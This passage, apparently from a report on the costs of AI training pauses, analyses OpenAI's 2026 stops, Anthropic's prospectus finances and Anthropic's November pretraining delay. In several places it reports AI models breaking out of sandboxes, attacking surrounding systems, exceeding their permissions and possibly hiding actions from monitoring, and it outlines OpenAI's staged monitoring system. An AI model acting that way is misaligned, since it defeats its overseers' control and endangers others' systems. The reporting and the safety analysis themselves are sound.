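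0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore fell from about a quarter of this compute to about a tenth, while the total shrank by only 2 percent or so.

Researchers found other experiments to run. OpenAI says that when new controls arrive, compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise." OpenAI chose which figures to publish, and they cover only one week and the reinforcement learning jobs it analyzed. They are still a useful check on more optimistic pause scenarios, such as the one in Gan's model where all the freed compute went to customers, who gained at once. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to serve more customers in August, but it mostly used the compute for more research. A pause that restricts one model, or one kind of training, will probably also shift compute to other research unless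 a rule like the AI Futures Project's requires that it go to customers.

The substitution also reduced the harm to OpenAI's research. The company describes "great cost and delays" to frontier work, and the teams that had to rebuild their experiments no doubt experienced them, but much of the compute was still producing results.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published the total cost. Experts whom Forlini consulted in early August estimated that the compute used to investigate the July incident cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company its size. Engineers' time and delays probably cost more. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and in September it lost whatever it had already spent on the training run it abandoned.

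The added monitoring is a lasting burden. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the frontier training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. For Astra, it monitors every internal use of tools.

The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (one of the short pieces of text that a model produces in sequence). When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to larger AI systems, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions as a whole. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they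 are expected to pause the job. Such small pauses have thus become a routine part of training.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, not to the company's total compute, though this varies widely between jobs. If Larsen and Dean's hypothetical developer put half of its research compute (32 percent of its total compute) into monitored inference, monitoring would take about 6.4 percent of the total (0.2 × 32). The research side could tolerate that loss. If the developer took the compute from customers instead, they would lose about a third of what they use, which is 19 percent of the total.

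An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, citing The Register. Because of the word "directly", the statement does not rule out higher prices later, and outsiders could not easily trace an increase to monitoring.

### What paying customers noticed

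Customers seem to have lost no existing service. The evidence for August is fairly direct. OpenAI told reporters that work on customer-facing products was continuing, and the inference it had stopped was in its own research clusters.

Indirect evidence suggests that the September pause did not affect customers. It covered tool-using inference by OpenAI's most capable models, which surely included GPT-6 Astra, released less than three weeks earlier. The company's October statement refers to the restart of "internal inference", which suggests that only its own staff had stopped. If the pause had also applied to customers, they would have lost Astra's ability to browse, run code and operate other software for 11 days, which would have been very hard to miss.

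Some customers did encounter new obstacles, but these came with the new model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. When a customer's own program sends the request, the task stops, so a company that leaves an agent working overnight could find the work unfinished in the morning. Customers could presumably avoid the extra checks by staying with an older model.

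Customers who were waiting for a better model lost a little more. eWeek expected businesses and consumers to wait longer for agents that can handle complex programming and use tools. Security firms had particular reason to want Astra, which is unusually good at finding flaws, but OpenAI at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Because of these firms' upgrade dependence, even a few weeks' delay matters if attackers find the flaws first. The length of the delay is unclear, because OpenAI had not announced a release date that outsiders could compare with the actual one.

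### New models kept arriving

The episode is weak evidence about frozen models because OpenAI's customers never had to rely on one for long. Only about six weeks passed between the first stop, on July 20, and the release of GPT-6 Astra. Many companies would take longer than that to approve a new software supplier.

The September pause came with a more serious interruption to OpenAI's release schedule. On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirmed that the company was holding the model back and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases. OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, just after shelving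 Astra, so customers still got a new model, though those who wanted the strongest one had to wait.

According to press reports, OpenAI's revenue rose quickly over the same weeks, but this doesn't show that a developer can stop training and prosper, because the growth includes whatever customers paid to use Astra. Even revenue from before September 3 is hard to interpret. Axios had reported on August 7 that a much more powerful model was coming, so a business that signed a yearly contract in mid-August may well have been paying for Astra in advance. Measuring what an unchanged product earns would require figures from a period when customers neither received a new model nor expected one, and August and September 2026 included no such period.

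The public also learned of the stops late. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. The press reported the September pause in its final week, and OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after training resumed. Customers and investors therefore had almost no time to act on the news that training had stopped. A pause of known length, announced in advance, might have affected them quite differently. Competitors kept training throughout, so the episode provides no evidence about a universal pause.

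### How a safety failure spreads to inference

The 2026 stops support part of the case for a training-only pause. OpenAI stopped frontier training for weeks at a time, apparently without interrupting service to customers. It could do this without redesigning the service because research and customer service already ran as separate operations. The stops don't show whether that separation would hold for years, as persistent faults piled up.

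The stops also show why a pause might not stay limited to training. Both times OpenAI stopped some inference along with the training, for a good technical reason. A model can break into computers only while it is running with tools, not while its weights are being adjusted. It runs with tools during the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, in evaluations, and in everyday use by staff or customers. If a developer stops training because its model attacked someone's computers, it has the same reason to stop running that model with tools anywhere.

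Customers avoided disruption in 2026 because OpenAI trusted the safeguards around its products. The models that broke out in July were running without the usual safeguards, and based on later tests, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This mattered because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, behaved badly without them. In 56 percent of attempts at a test that OpenAI built after the incident, it tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never did so in the same test.

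Outsiders have only partly supported OpenAI's confidence. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, reported new weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs. If such a weakness had come to light alongside the breakout in September, a cautious developer might have had to suspend tool use for customers too.

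This would have hurt some customers much more than others. The dentist with the dictated letters needs few tools or none and could have carried on. A software company whose agents write and run code all day would have lost most of what it pays for, even though the model was still available. Agents are the part of the business that a safety failure is most likely to interrupt, so the more customers rely on them, the less certain it is that a training-only pause will leave their service undisturbed.

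## What Anthropic's share prospectus says about revenue from new models

OpenAI's stops were too short to show what a developer earns once its product stops improving. Better evidence came on October 26, 2026, when its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public for the first time. The United States requires a company doing this to publish a prospectus covering its accounts, contracts and business risks, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them.

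Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included accounts only up to June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16,956 million from July to September, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. At the third-quarter pace, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

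Anthropic is plainly counting on growth. Skeptics of a training-only pause also claim that the company can grow only by releasing better models, which is harder to show.

### Customers can leave, but the contracts stay

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for how much they use its models. It expects this "pay-for-intelligence" arrangement to keep bringing in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Five customers supply about a quarter of revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, note that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

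Much of Anthropic's revenue also comes through other companies. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that the three cloud providers sell Claude to their own customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. This makes Claude easy to buy, but customers can probably also switch away easily, because a company that gets Claude through its cloud account can usually get a competing model there too. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud providers could favor their own models.

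Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company has to book much of its compute years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Compute and infrastructure took 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts the third-quarter figure at about $10 billion, or 59 percent of revenue.

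About $5 billion of the third quarter's compute came from short-term deals, which cost Anthropic much more than its multi-year contracts. The company blames the quarter's operating loss mainly on these deals and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. During a training pause it could let the short-term deals lapse, so its compute bill might fall at first, but the multi-year contracts would remain a problem.

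### How much of the $895.4 billion is fixed

The total covers purchase commitments and leases, and according to Rijo it includes deals that Anthropic signed after September 30. It leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Reports on the October filing gave much lower totals because they counted different things:

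- **$417 billion.** Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* counts what Anthropic has agreed since late 2025 to pay for renting chips and servers, however its business goes. The newspaper adds that the sum could nearly double with contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.
- **About $450 billion.** The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier draft. The figure covers cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel.
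- **About $637 billion.** Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the contracts with seven named suppliers.
- **Up to $807 billion.** Muppidi and Hirsch give a New York Times tally of all the contracts in the October filing, including conditional ones.

Between October 26 and November 2 the total also grew. The commitment to Google alone went from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

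Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. These payments total about $276 billion, using the newer Google figure. But starting in 2027, Anthropic can end a lease with SpaceX by giving 90 days' notice. Some of the other contracts depend on suppliers delivering the capacity.

If the $417 billion is the fixed part of the $807 billion in October commitments, Anthropic could not get out of about 52 percent of them. The same share of $895.4 billion would be roughly $460 billion, or nearly seven years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. This is an estimate, since the deals added later may be stricter or looser than the earlier ones.

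Yeni Safak also gets "nearly 13 years" of revenue, but it divides the $417 billion by revenue at the slower pace of the first half of 2026, about $33 billion a year. The ratio is the same only because both the commitments and the revenue are about half as large.

The ratio is 13 years, but the contracts run as late as 2045, so Anthropic does not need all the money soon. The $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, is more worrying. It is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and Anthropic must also pay its staff. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes from the October filing that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

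### What Anthropic tells investors about falling behind

Anthropic writes in the prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that "any failure to do so could adversely affect our business" (The Business Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026). It also warns that a training run can take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail (Financial Express, 2026). According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic also expects that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

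Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". These measures may soon have more effect. In the November amendment, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of a dramatic speed-up in progress caused by AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules.

Such warnings are weak evidence by themselves. Muppidi and Hirsch count 94 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, and a company has good reason to list any misfortune that shareholders might later sue over. The business plan is stronger evidence. On thezvi's reading, the plan depends on AI systems that help build their successors, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without them. The newsletter also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

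Neither warning is about a universal pause, in which competitors would stop too, so the prospectus does not prove that every pause would ruin a developer.

### Does the 80 percent figure show upgrade dependence?

Yeni Safak reports that models released within the previous six months earned over 80 percent of "last quarter's revenue", which suggests that Anthropic depends on new models. The newspaper is paraphrasing the prospectus, not quoting it, and does not name the quarter. It could be the second or the third, because the October filing had full accounts only to June but some figures to September.

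Anthropic's growth alone could produce a number like this. In the table, revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the full-year figure in Financial Express' October article minus revenue for the first nine months. The last column gives the growth in quarterly revenue over the previous six months as a share of that quarter's revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Share added in six months |
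|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | not calculated |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 82% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 72% |

Even if no customer had moved a task from an old model to a new one, and only the added spending had gone to new models, 82 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would have come from models less than six months old. If the newspaper's figure is for that quarter, it is what one would expect from any company that grows this fast and sells its newest product to new customers.

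Existing customers have also moved to newer models, and not always because they needed a better one. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A company that switched to save money might have been just as happy with the old model at a lower price. Anthropic also retires old models, which forces their remaining users to move.

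So the figure does not separate customers who need better models from those who just end up on the newest one. Still, better models may well explain the growth in the table. Customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who left. Some customers now use the models for work that older versions could not do. Others have only extended a tool that already worked from one team to the whole company. A training pause would stop the first kind of growth but not the second.

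The third quarter is a rough test of whether customers just move to whatever Anthropic released last. Anthropic had recent models on sale, but according to thezvi people disliked three versions of Opus in a row and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Growth dropped to 47 percent, which suggests that customers compare Anthropic with its rivals.

There are other explanations. Use may fall in the summer, and some customers objected to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, another of its models. *Understanding AI* says demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may be close to saturation. Some revenue may have come from developers who buy Claude's answers to train their own systems, which Anthropic has been trying to limit. The 47 percent growth is also almost exactly that of the last quarter of 2025, so the first half of 2026 may have been the exception.

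On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic's revenue depends on keeping up with rivals, which a universal pause would not threaten, rather than on progress itself.

### How fast a frozen product loses its price

Developers can charge a lot for a model only while few others can do the same work. Yeni Safak cites data from Morningstar, an investment research firm, showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. That is a drop of 97 percent in about 22 months, equivalent to halving every four to five months.

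Morningstar's figure probably overstates how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, because the average price also falls when customers switch to smaller models. The research institute Epoch AI provides a closer measure, finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September.

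Suppose an insurer pays Anthropic a dollar to assess each claim because no other model does it reliably. Four months later, an open-weight model can do it for 50 cents, so Anthropic must match that price or lose the insurer. Normally, Anthropic would have a newer model by then that could handle disputed claims the cheaper model gets wrong, and it could charge a dollar for those. If training were paused, it would have no new model to sell at the old price.

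Open models processed 13 percent of the text on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money that customers spent there. Vercel's customers seem to send routine work to cheap models and pay Anthropic for the rest. Other markets probably move more slowly, because software developers can change models more easily than a hospital or a bank can.

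A universal pause would slow the fall in prices. Part of the fall comes from training smaller models that match older, larger ones, and a strict pause would end that. Better software for running models and cheaper chips would still lower costs, and developers could still accept thinner profits. If the 20 percent price cut in September accounts for part of Opus 5.5's 40 percent saving, the model must also have needed about a quarter less paid work per task (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). Anthropic could have cut the price without training anything, but the reduction in work probably came from the new model.

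How fast cheaper equivalents catch up during a pause depends on its wording. The 2023 open letter would have let every competitor train models up to the level of GPT-4, so the leader would have lost its advantage. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, competitors could not legally repeat the leader's training run, so the leader would keep much more of its pricing power even though it could not train a better model. Investors would therefore prefer the treaty's rule, while customers would prefer the letter's.

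Lower prices do not necessarily reduce revenue, since customers may buy more. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if use keeps growing at its current pace. It is doubtful that use would grow that fast during a pause, because some of the current growth comes from models gaining new abilities.

### A frozen Anthropic in numbers

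A simple calculation shows how differently a unilateral and a universal pause would affect a company with Anthropic's contracts. It starts from third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and makes four assumptions:

- Anthropic pays $70 billion a year under its compute commitments, the amount due in the next 12 months, and cancels nothing. At that rate the $895.4 billion would last almost 13 years.
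- Its other costs stay at $22 billion a year. Third-quarter operating costs were about $17.5 billion, and subtracting $10 billion for compute and the $2 billion non-cash charge leaves $5.5 billion a quarter.
- It begins with the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that it held at the end of June, and raises no new money.
- In a universal pause, the price of its models halves every year, which is slower than Morningstar's figure because fewer cheap new models would appear.

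Anthropic would therefore spend $92 billion a year, so it would need about 36 percent more revenue than it takes in now to break even.

| Pause | Assumed effect on customers | Revenue in years 1, 2 and 3 | Reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Revenue falls 20% a quarter | $50bn, $21bn, $8bn | After just over two years |
| Universal | Use grows 60% a year | $63bn, $50bn, $40bn | Early in the fourth year |
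| Universal | Use doubles every year | $68bn, $68bn, $68bn | In the sixth year |
| Universal | Use triples every year | $79bn, $119bn, $179bn | Never; surplus from the second year |

Nobody has measured how fast customers would leave a developer that stopped training new models. If Anthropic paused alone and lost 20 percent of its customers' spending each quarter, it would owe more under its contracts in the second year than it could earn in several years. That loss would be slower than the shift on Vercel, where the share of text that went to closed models fell from 87 percent to less than half in four months.

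The universal cases depend almost entirely on how much more people would use a model that no longer improves. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter while prices fell, so use must have grown even more. Tripling looks modest by comparison, but the past year's growth came with a series of new models, and a pause would leave only the growth from wider adoption. A doubling of use is a reasonable guess for the first year, when many firms would still be introducing tools they had only tried out, but it is much less likely in the fourth.

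The calculation is too pessimistic in that Anthropic could cancel some contracts. If it immediately got out of half its compute payments, the unilateral case would last nearly four years instead of two. The calculation is also too optimistic, because serving three times as much work would take more compute unless the models became more efficient, and the table includes no purchases beyond the existing commitments.

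In every row of the table, Anthropic can pay its suppliers for at least two years and keep its models running. The dentist whose letters depend on Claude would therefore keep the service for that long even if Anthropic paused alone. If Anthropic then went bankrupt, a new owner might raise prices for the remaining customers or close services that too few people used. A six-week or six-month pause would cost Anthropic sales and perhaps some large customers, but its reserves would easily cover the loss.

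### What investors are paying for

The prospectus gives no valuation, so estimates come from private deals and the press. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. *The Business Times*, carrying a Reuters report, put the company's value in late October at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier.

A valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. It cannot be compared with profits in the usual way because Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter. Asianet Newsable gives an adjusted operating margin of about 15 percent, which leaves out some costs. At that margin, adjusted operating profit would be about $10 billion a year, and the valuation would be almost 150 times that.

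Anthropic would be worth far less if it stopped growing. Suppose it kept its current revenue of $68 billion and, once its contracts allowed, turned 30 percent of that into profit after tax, a very good margin for any business. It would earn about $20 billion a year and, at 20 times earnings, an ordinary price for a steady company, be worth about $400 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the $1.5 trillion valuation depends on growth that has not yet happened. Some of that growth could come from more people using today's models, so the share that depends on new ones is smaller, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

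Investors can lose a great deal without customers noticing. Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, a loss of more than seven times its annual revenue, but Claude went on working as before. An investor who bought at the higher price depended on upgrades, or at least on growth, whether or not customers did.

Anthropic's reported losses are a misleading guide to how a fall in its value would affect it. The company lost $104.0 billion in the nine months to September, but $94.3 billion of that came from notes that its backers can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. If a pause halved Anthropic's valuation while the notes were still outstanding, the same rules would produce a very large paper profit, even though the company would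 be less able to raise money.

Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to resume training. The seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and as a public benefit corporation Anthropic must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects against those of its shareholders. The founders could accept a lower share price for the sake of a pause, but Anthropic would still have to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft. With more than $800 billion in commitments, it will probably need to sell shares or borrow again before the last contract ends.

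## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 and its competitors' releases

On November 30, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic amended its prospectus, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No government ordered the delay, and no competitor joined it. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, so the announcement could also affect its share price.

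### What Anthropic held back

Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to better protect the new model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. Both are easier to do before pretraining than after it. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic is reviewing its pretraining data, and it could not simply remove bad data from a finished model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

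Several news reports conflated separate measures that Anthropic took. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay in releasing the latest model. But the six-week delay applies to the training of a model that does not exist yet. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which concerns models it has already trained. That pause will last until the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and he gave no end date.

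| Activity | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Starts in January 2027 or later, instead of November |
| General release of new frontier models | Some launches wait for better misuse classifiers |
| Staff use of one frontier model | Limited during further testing |
| Using a new frontier model to develop its successors | A trial wait of 14 days after training ends |
| Smaller in-house research | Continues |
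| Sale of current Claude models | Continues |

The last row matters most to supporters of a training-only pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms that the delay does not change the availability of current models.

Anthropic moved some staff away from serving its existing models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, have moved to safety and security work indefinitely, and that more than 100 others are following. Inference engineers make models faster and cheaper to run. Customers are unlikely to notice the loss of a few dozen of them, but a long pause that kept drawing on the same teams might make the service slower or more expensive.

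If pretraining, post-training and safety tests take five months in all, the pretraining delay will not affect customers until mid-April 2027, when a model begun in mid-November would have gone on sale. A model begun in early January would go on sale in early June. The pause in releases affects customers sooner because it holds back models that are already trained.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated whether the delay was real under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Archimedes suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation and would need its chips for post-training anyway. Jacob Young answered that someone inside would probably expose a sham that the chief executive had announced so publicly. Both could be right, since a sincere delay may still free chips for post-training, much as OpenAI's August restrictions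 freed chips for other experiments. In that case Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress, and its customers might get improved versions of current models sooner.

### Why Amodei wants a law

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Eleven weeks later, he asked Congress to require this. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the voluntary accord on self-policing that AI companies had signed with President Trump, but argued that a single company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own record supports his argument, since early in 2026 it loosened its pledge to halt dangerous work. thezvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that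 the laboratories have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Amodei would accept a much longer wait under a law than alone. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic, acting alone, is trying 14 days. Leading American developers are so close together that a company waiting 90 days by itself could lose its whole lead over its nearest rival. If everyone waited, nobody would fall behind because of the wait. Customers could still use the new model during the wait, which applies only to research on its successors.

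He also proposes risk assessments before training as well as before release, mandatory tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and a rule that ties capability to safety. For that rule, according to Johnson, he considered limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research, but he preferred to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Developers could then keep advancing by making safer models, whereas a compute limit would restrict careful and careless developers equally.

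The rule would cover more than training, since authorities could block "the training or deployment" of a model, in the words WPXI quotes. Blocking the deployment of an unreleased model only postpones an upgrade. But if lawmakers extended the power to models already on sale, an agency that found a danger after release could take away a model that businesses were using. The law would then need a procedure such as a notice period in which customers could move to an older model.

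Amodei still rejects a complete stop. He worries about authoritarian states, and he also cites the technology's great benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on who else pauses. thezvi therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and suspects that he would not. The answer matters to anyone who cites Amodei against a universal pause, because his best-known objection is to a pause that China ignores.

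No law will be in place within six weeks. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly to any bill they pass. Anthropic will not know what rules its rivals will face when it has to decide whether to start pretraining.

### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

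OpenAI did not announce a delay. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which does not mention Anthropic. They propose that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

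Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one a probability *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity doesn't capture every improvement that matters to customers. Pretraining lowers perplexity because it consists largely of learning to predict the next token, but step-by-step reasoning makes a model more useful without necessarily lowering it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged this gap and the difficulty of comparing scores between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit based on perplexity alone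 would restrain pretraining while companies kept selling upgrades that came from better reasoning. Customers would like that, but it would weaken the limit considerably. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which might close some of the gap.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to Diario TI, the two plans differ mainly in who decides, with OpenAI relying on an agreement among laboratories and Anthropic on the law. Amodei did welcome the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

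The two companies agree that pausing before rivals do puts a company at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. They also write that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that wants its competitors to accept shared rules has reason to emphasize its losses from pausing, so the statement is weak evidence of how many customers OpenAI lost.

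### What customers could buy instead

Anthropic's customers could easily find a newer model elsewhere. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's essay. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google claims ranks first on a coding-agent index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Anthropic sells a lot of programming work, so a rival with a better coding model threatens it more than one whose model is only better at writing.

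Neon went on sale twelve days before Amodei announced the delay, so Google did not release it to exploit the announcement. A customer who moved from Claude to Neon on November 20 was responding to Neon, not to the delay. Still, because the pause was unilateral, Google had no reason to wait for Anthropic's misuse classifiers, and a business that wanted the newest coding model in late November could buy one from Google.

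A single day's spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach many companies' models, can't show how many customers left Claude. Spending varies from day to day, and customers often try a new model for a week before deciding whether to keep it. Finding an effect of the delay would require comparing how fast Claude's share of spending changed between November 18 and 30 with how fast it changed in the following weeks. Even then, another company might release a model in December and distort the comparison.

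The summer shift to open-weight models on Vercel is better evidence that software developers switch easily, and Anthropic's slower third quarter may be further evidence. In both cases customers had something better or cheaper to move to, as they would during a unilateral pause.

Easy switching makes a short pause less harmful to Anthropic than it looks. A programmer who can replace Claude with Neon by changing one setting can change it back when the next Claude arrives, so Anthropic would lose that programmer's spending for six weeks or a few months. A bank might need half a year to approve a new supplier and would then sign a contract for a year or more, so Anthropic could lose it for much longer. But the bank is unlikely to begin that process just because one model is six weeks late. Anthropic's greatest risk is probably losing large customers who are choosing a supplier when its newest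 model looks old.

A software company that relies on upgrades, like the bookkeeping firm, has little trouble either way if it can use more than one supplier. But because customers can switch, a pause by one developer does little to slow AI as a whole.

### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

How much six weeks matters depends on the competitor. The table compares six weeks, or about 1.4 months, with three estimates of the gaps between developers. Amodei's estimate of a "few months" between American developers appears as three months.

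| Competitors | Estimated gap | Share of the gap in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Other leading American developers | Rarely more than 3 months (Amodei) | 46% or more |
| Open-weight models | About 4 months behind closed ones (Epoch AI) | 35% |
| Chinese laboratories | 6 to 7 months behind (ChinaTalk) | 20% to 23% |

The gap between Anthropic and other American developers matters most for revenue, because customers who want the best model will look to those developers first. Google's claim about Neon and the response to Astra suggest that Anthropic was already behind on some kinds of work, in which case the delay will make catching up take longer.

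The open-weight gap limits how long Anthropic can charge a premium for a new ability. A six-week training delay leaves about six weeks without a premium before the next one begins, during which some customers pay the lower price, but it does not shorten the premium period for a model already on sale. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average across the frontier, and the gap for a particular skill, such as long programming tasks, may be longer or shorter.

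METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that rate, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before. The faster pace also increases any advantage to a competitor that keeps training.

RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, thinks OpenAI lost about as much time to its safety problems in the autumn as Anthropic has now given up. That is an informal guess, and OpenAI's two announced stops totaled about three and a half weeks. But if the guess is roughly correct, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI hardly changed, and Google gained on both.

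RogerDearnaley also believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, much harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies have started to fall behind as a result. If so, Anthropic might be less worried about losing six weeks than it would have been a year ago. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would presumably fall behind as well, and Epoch AI's estimate may soon need revising.

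### How investors took the news

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher that day, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9 percent higher at $106.45, according to WPXI. That puts the previous close at $91.88 and the opening price at about $98.

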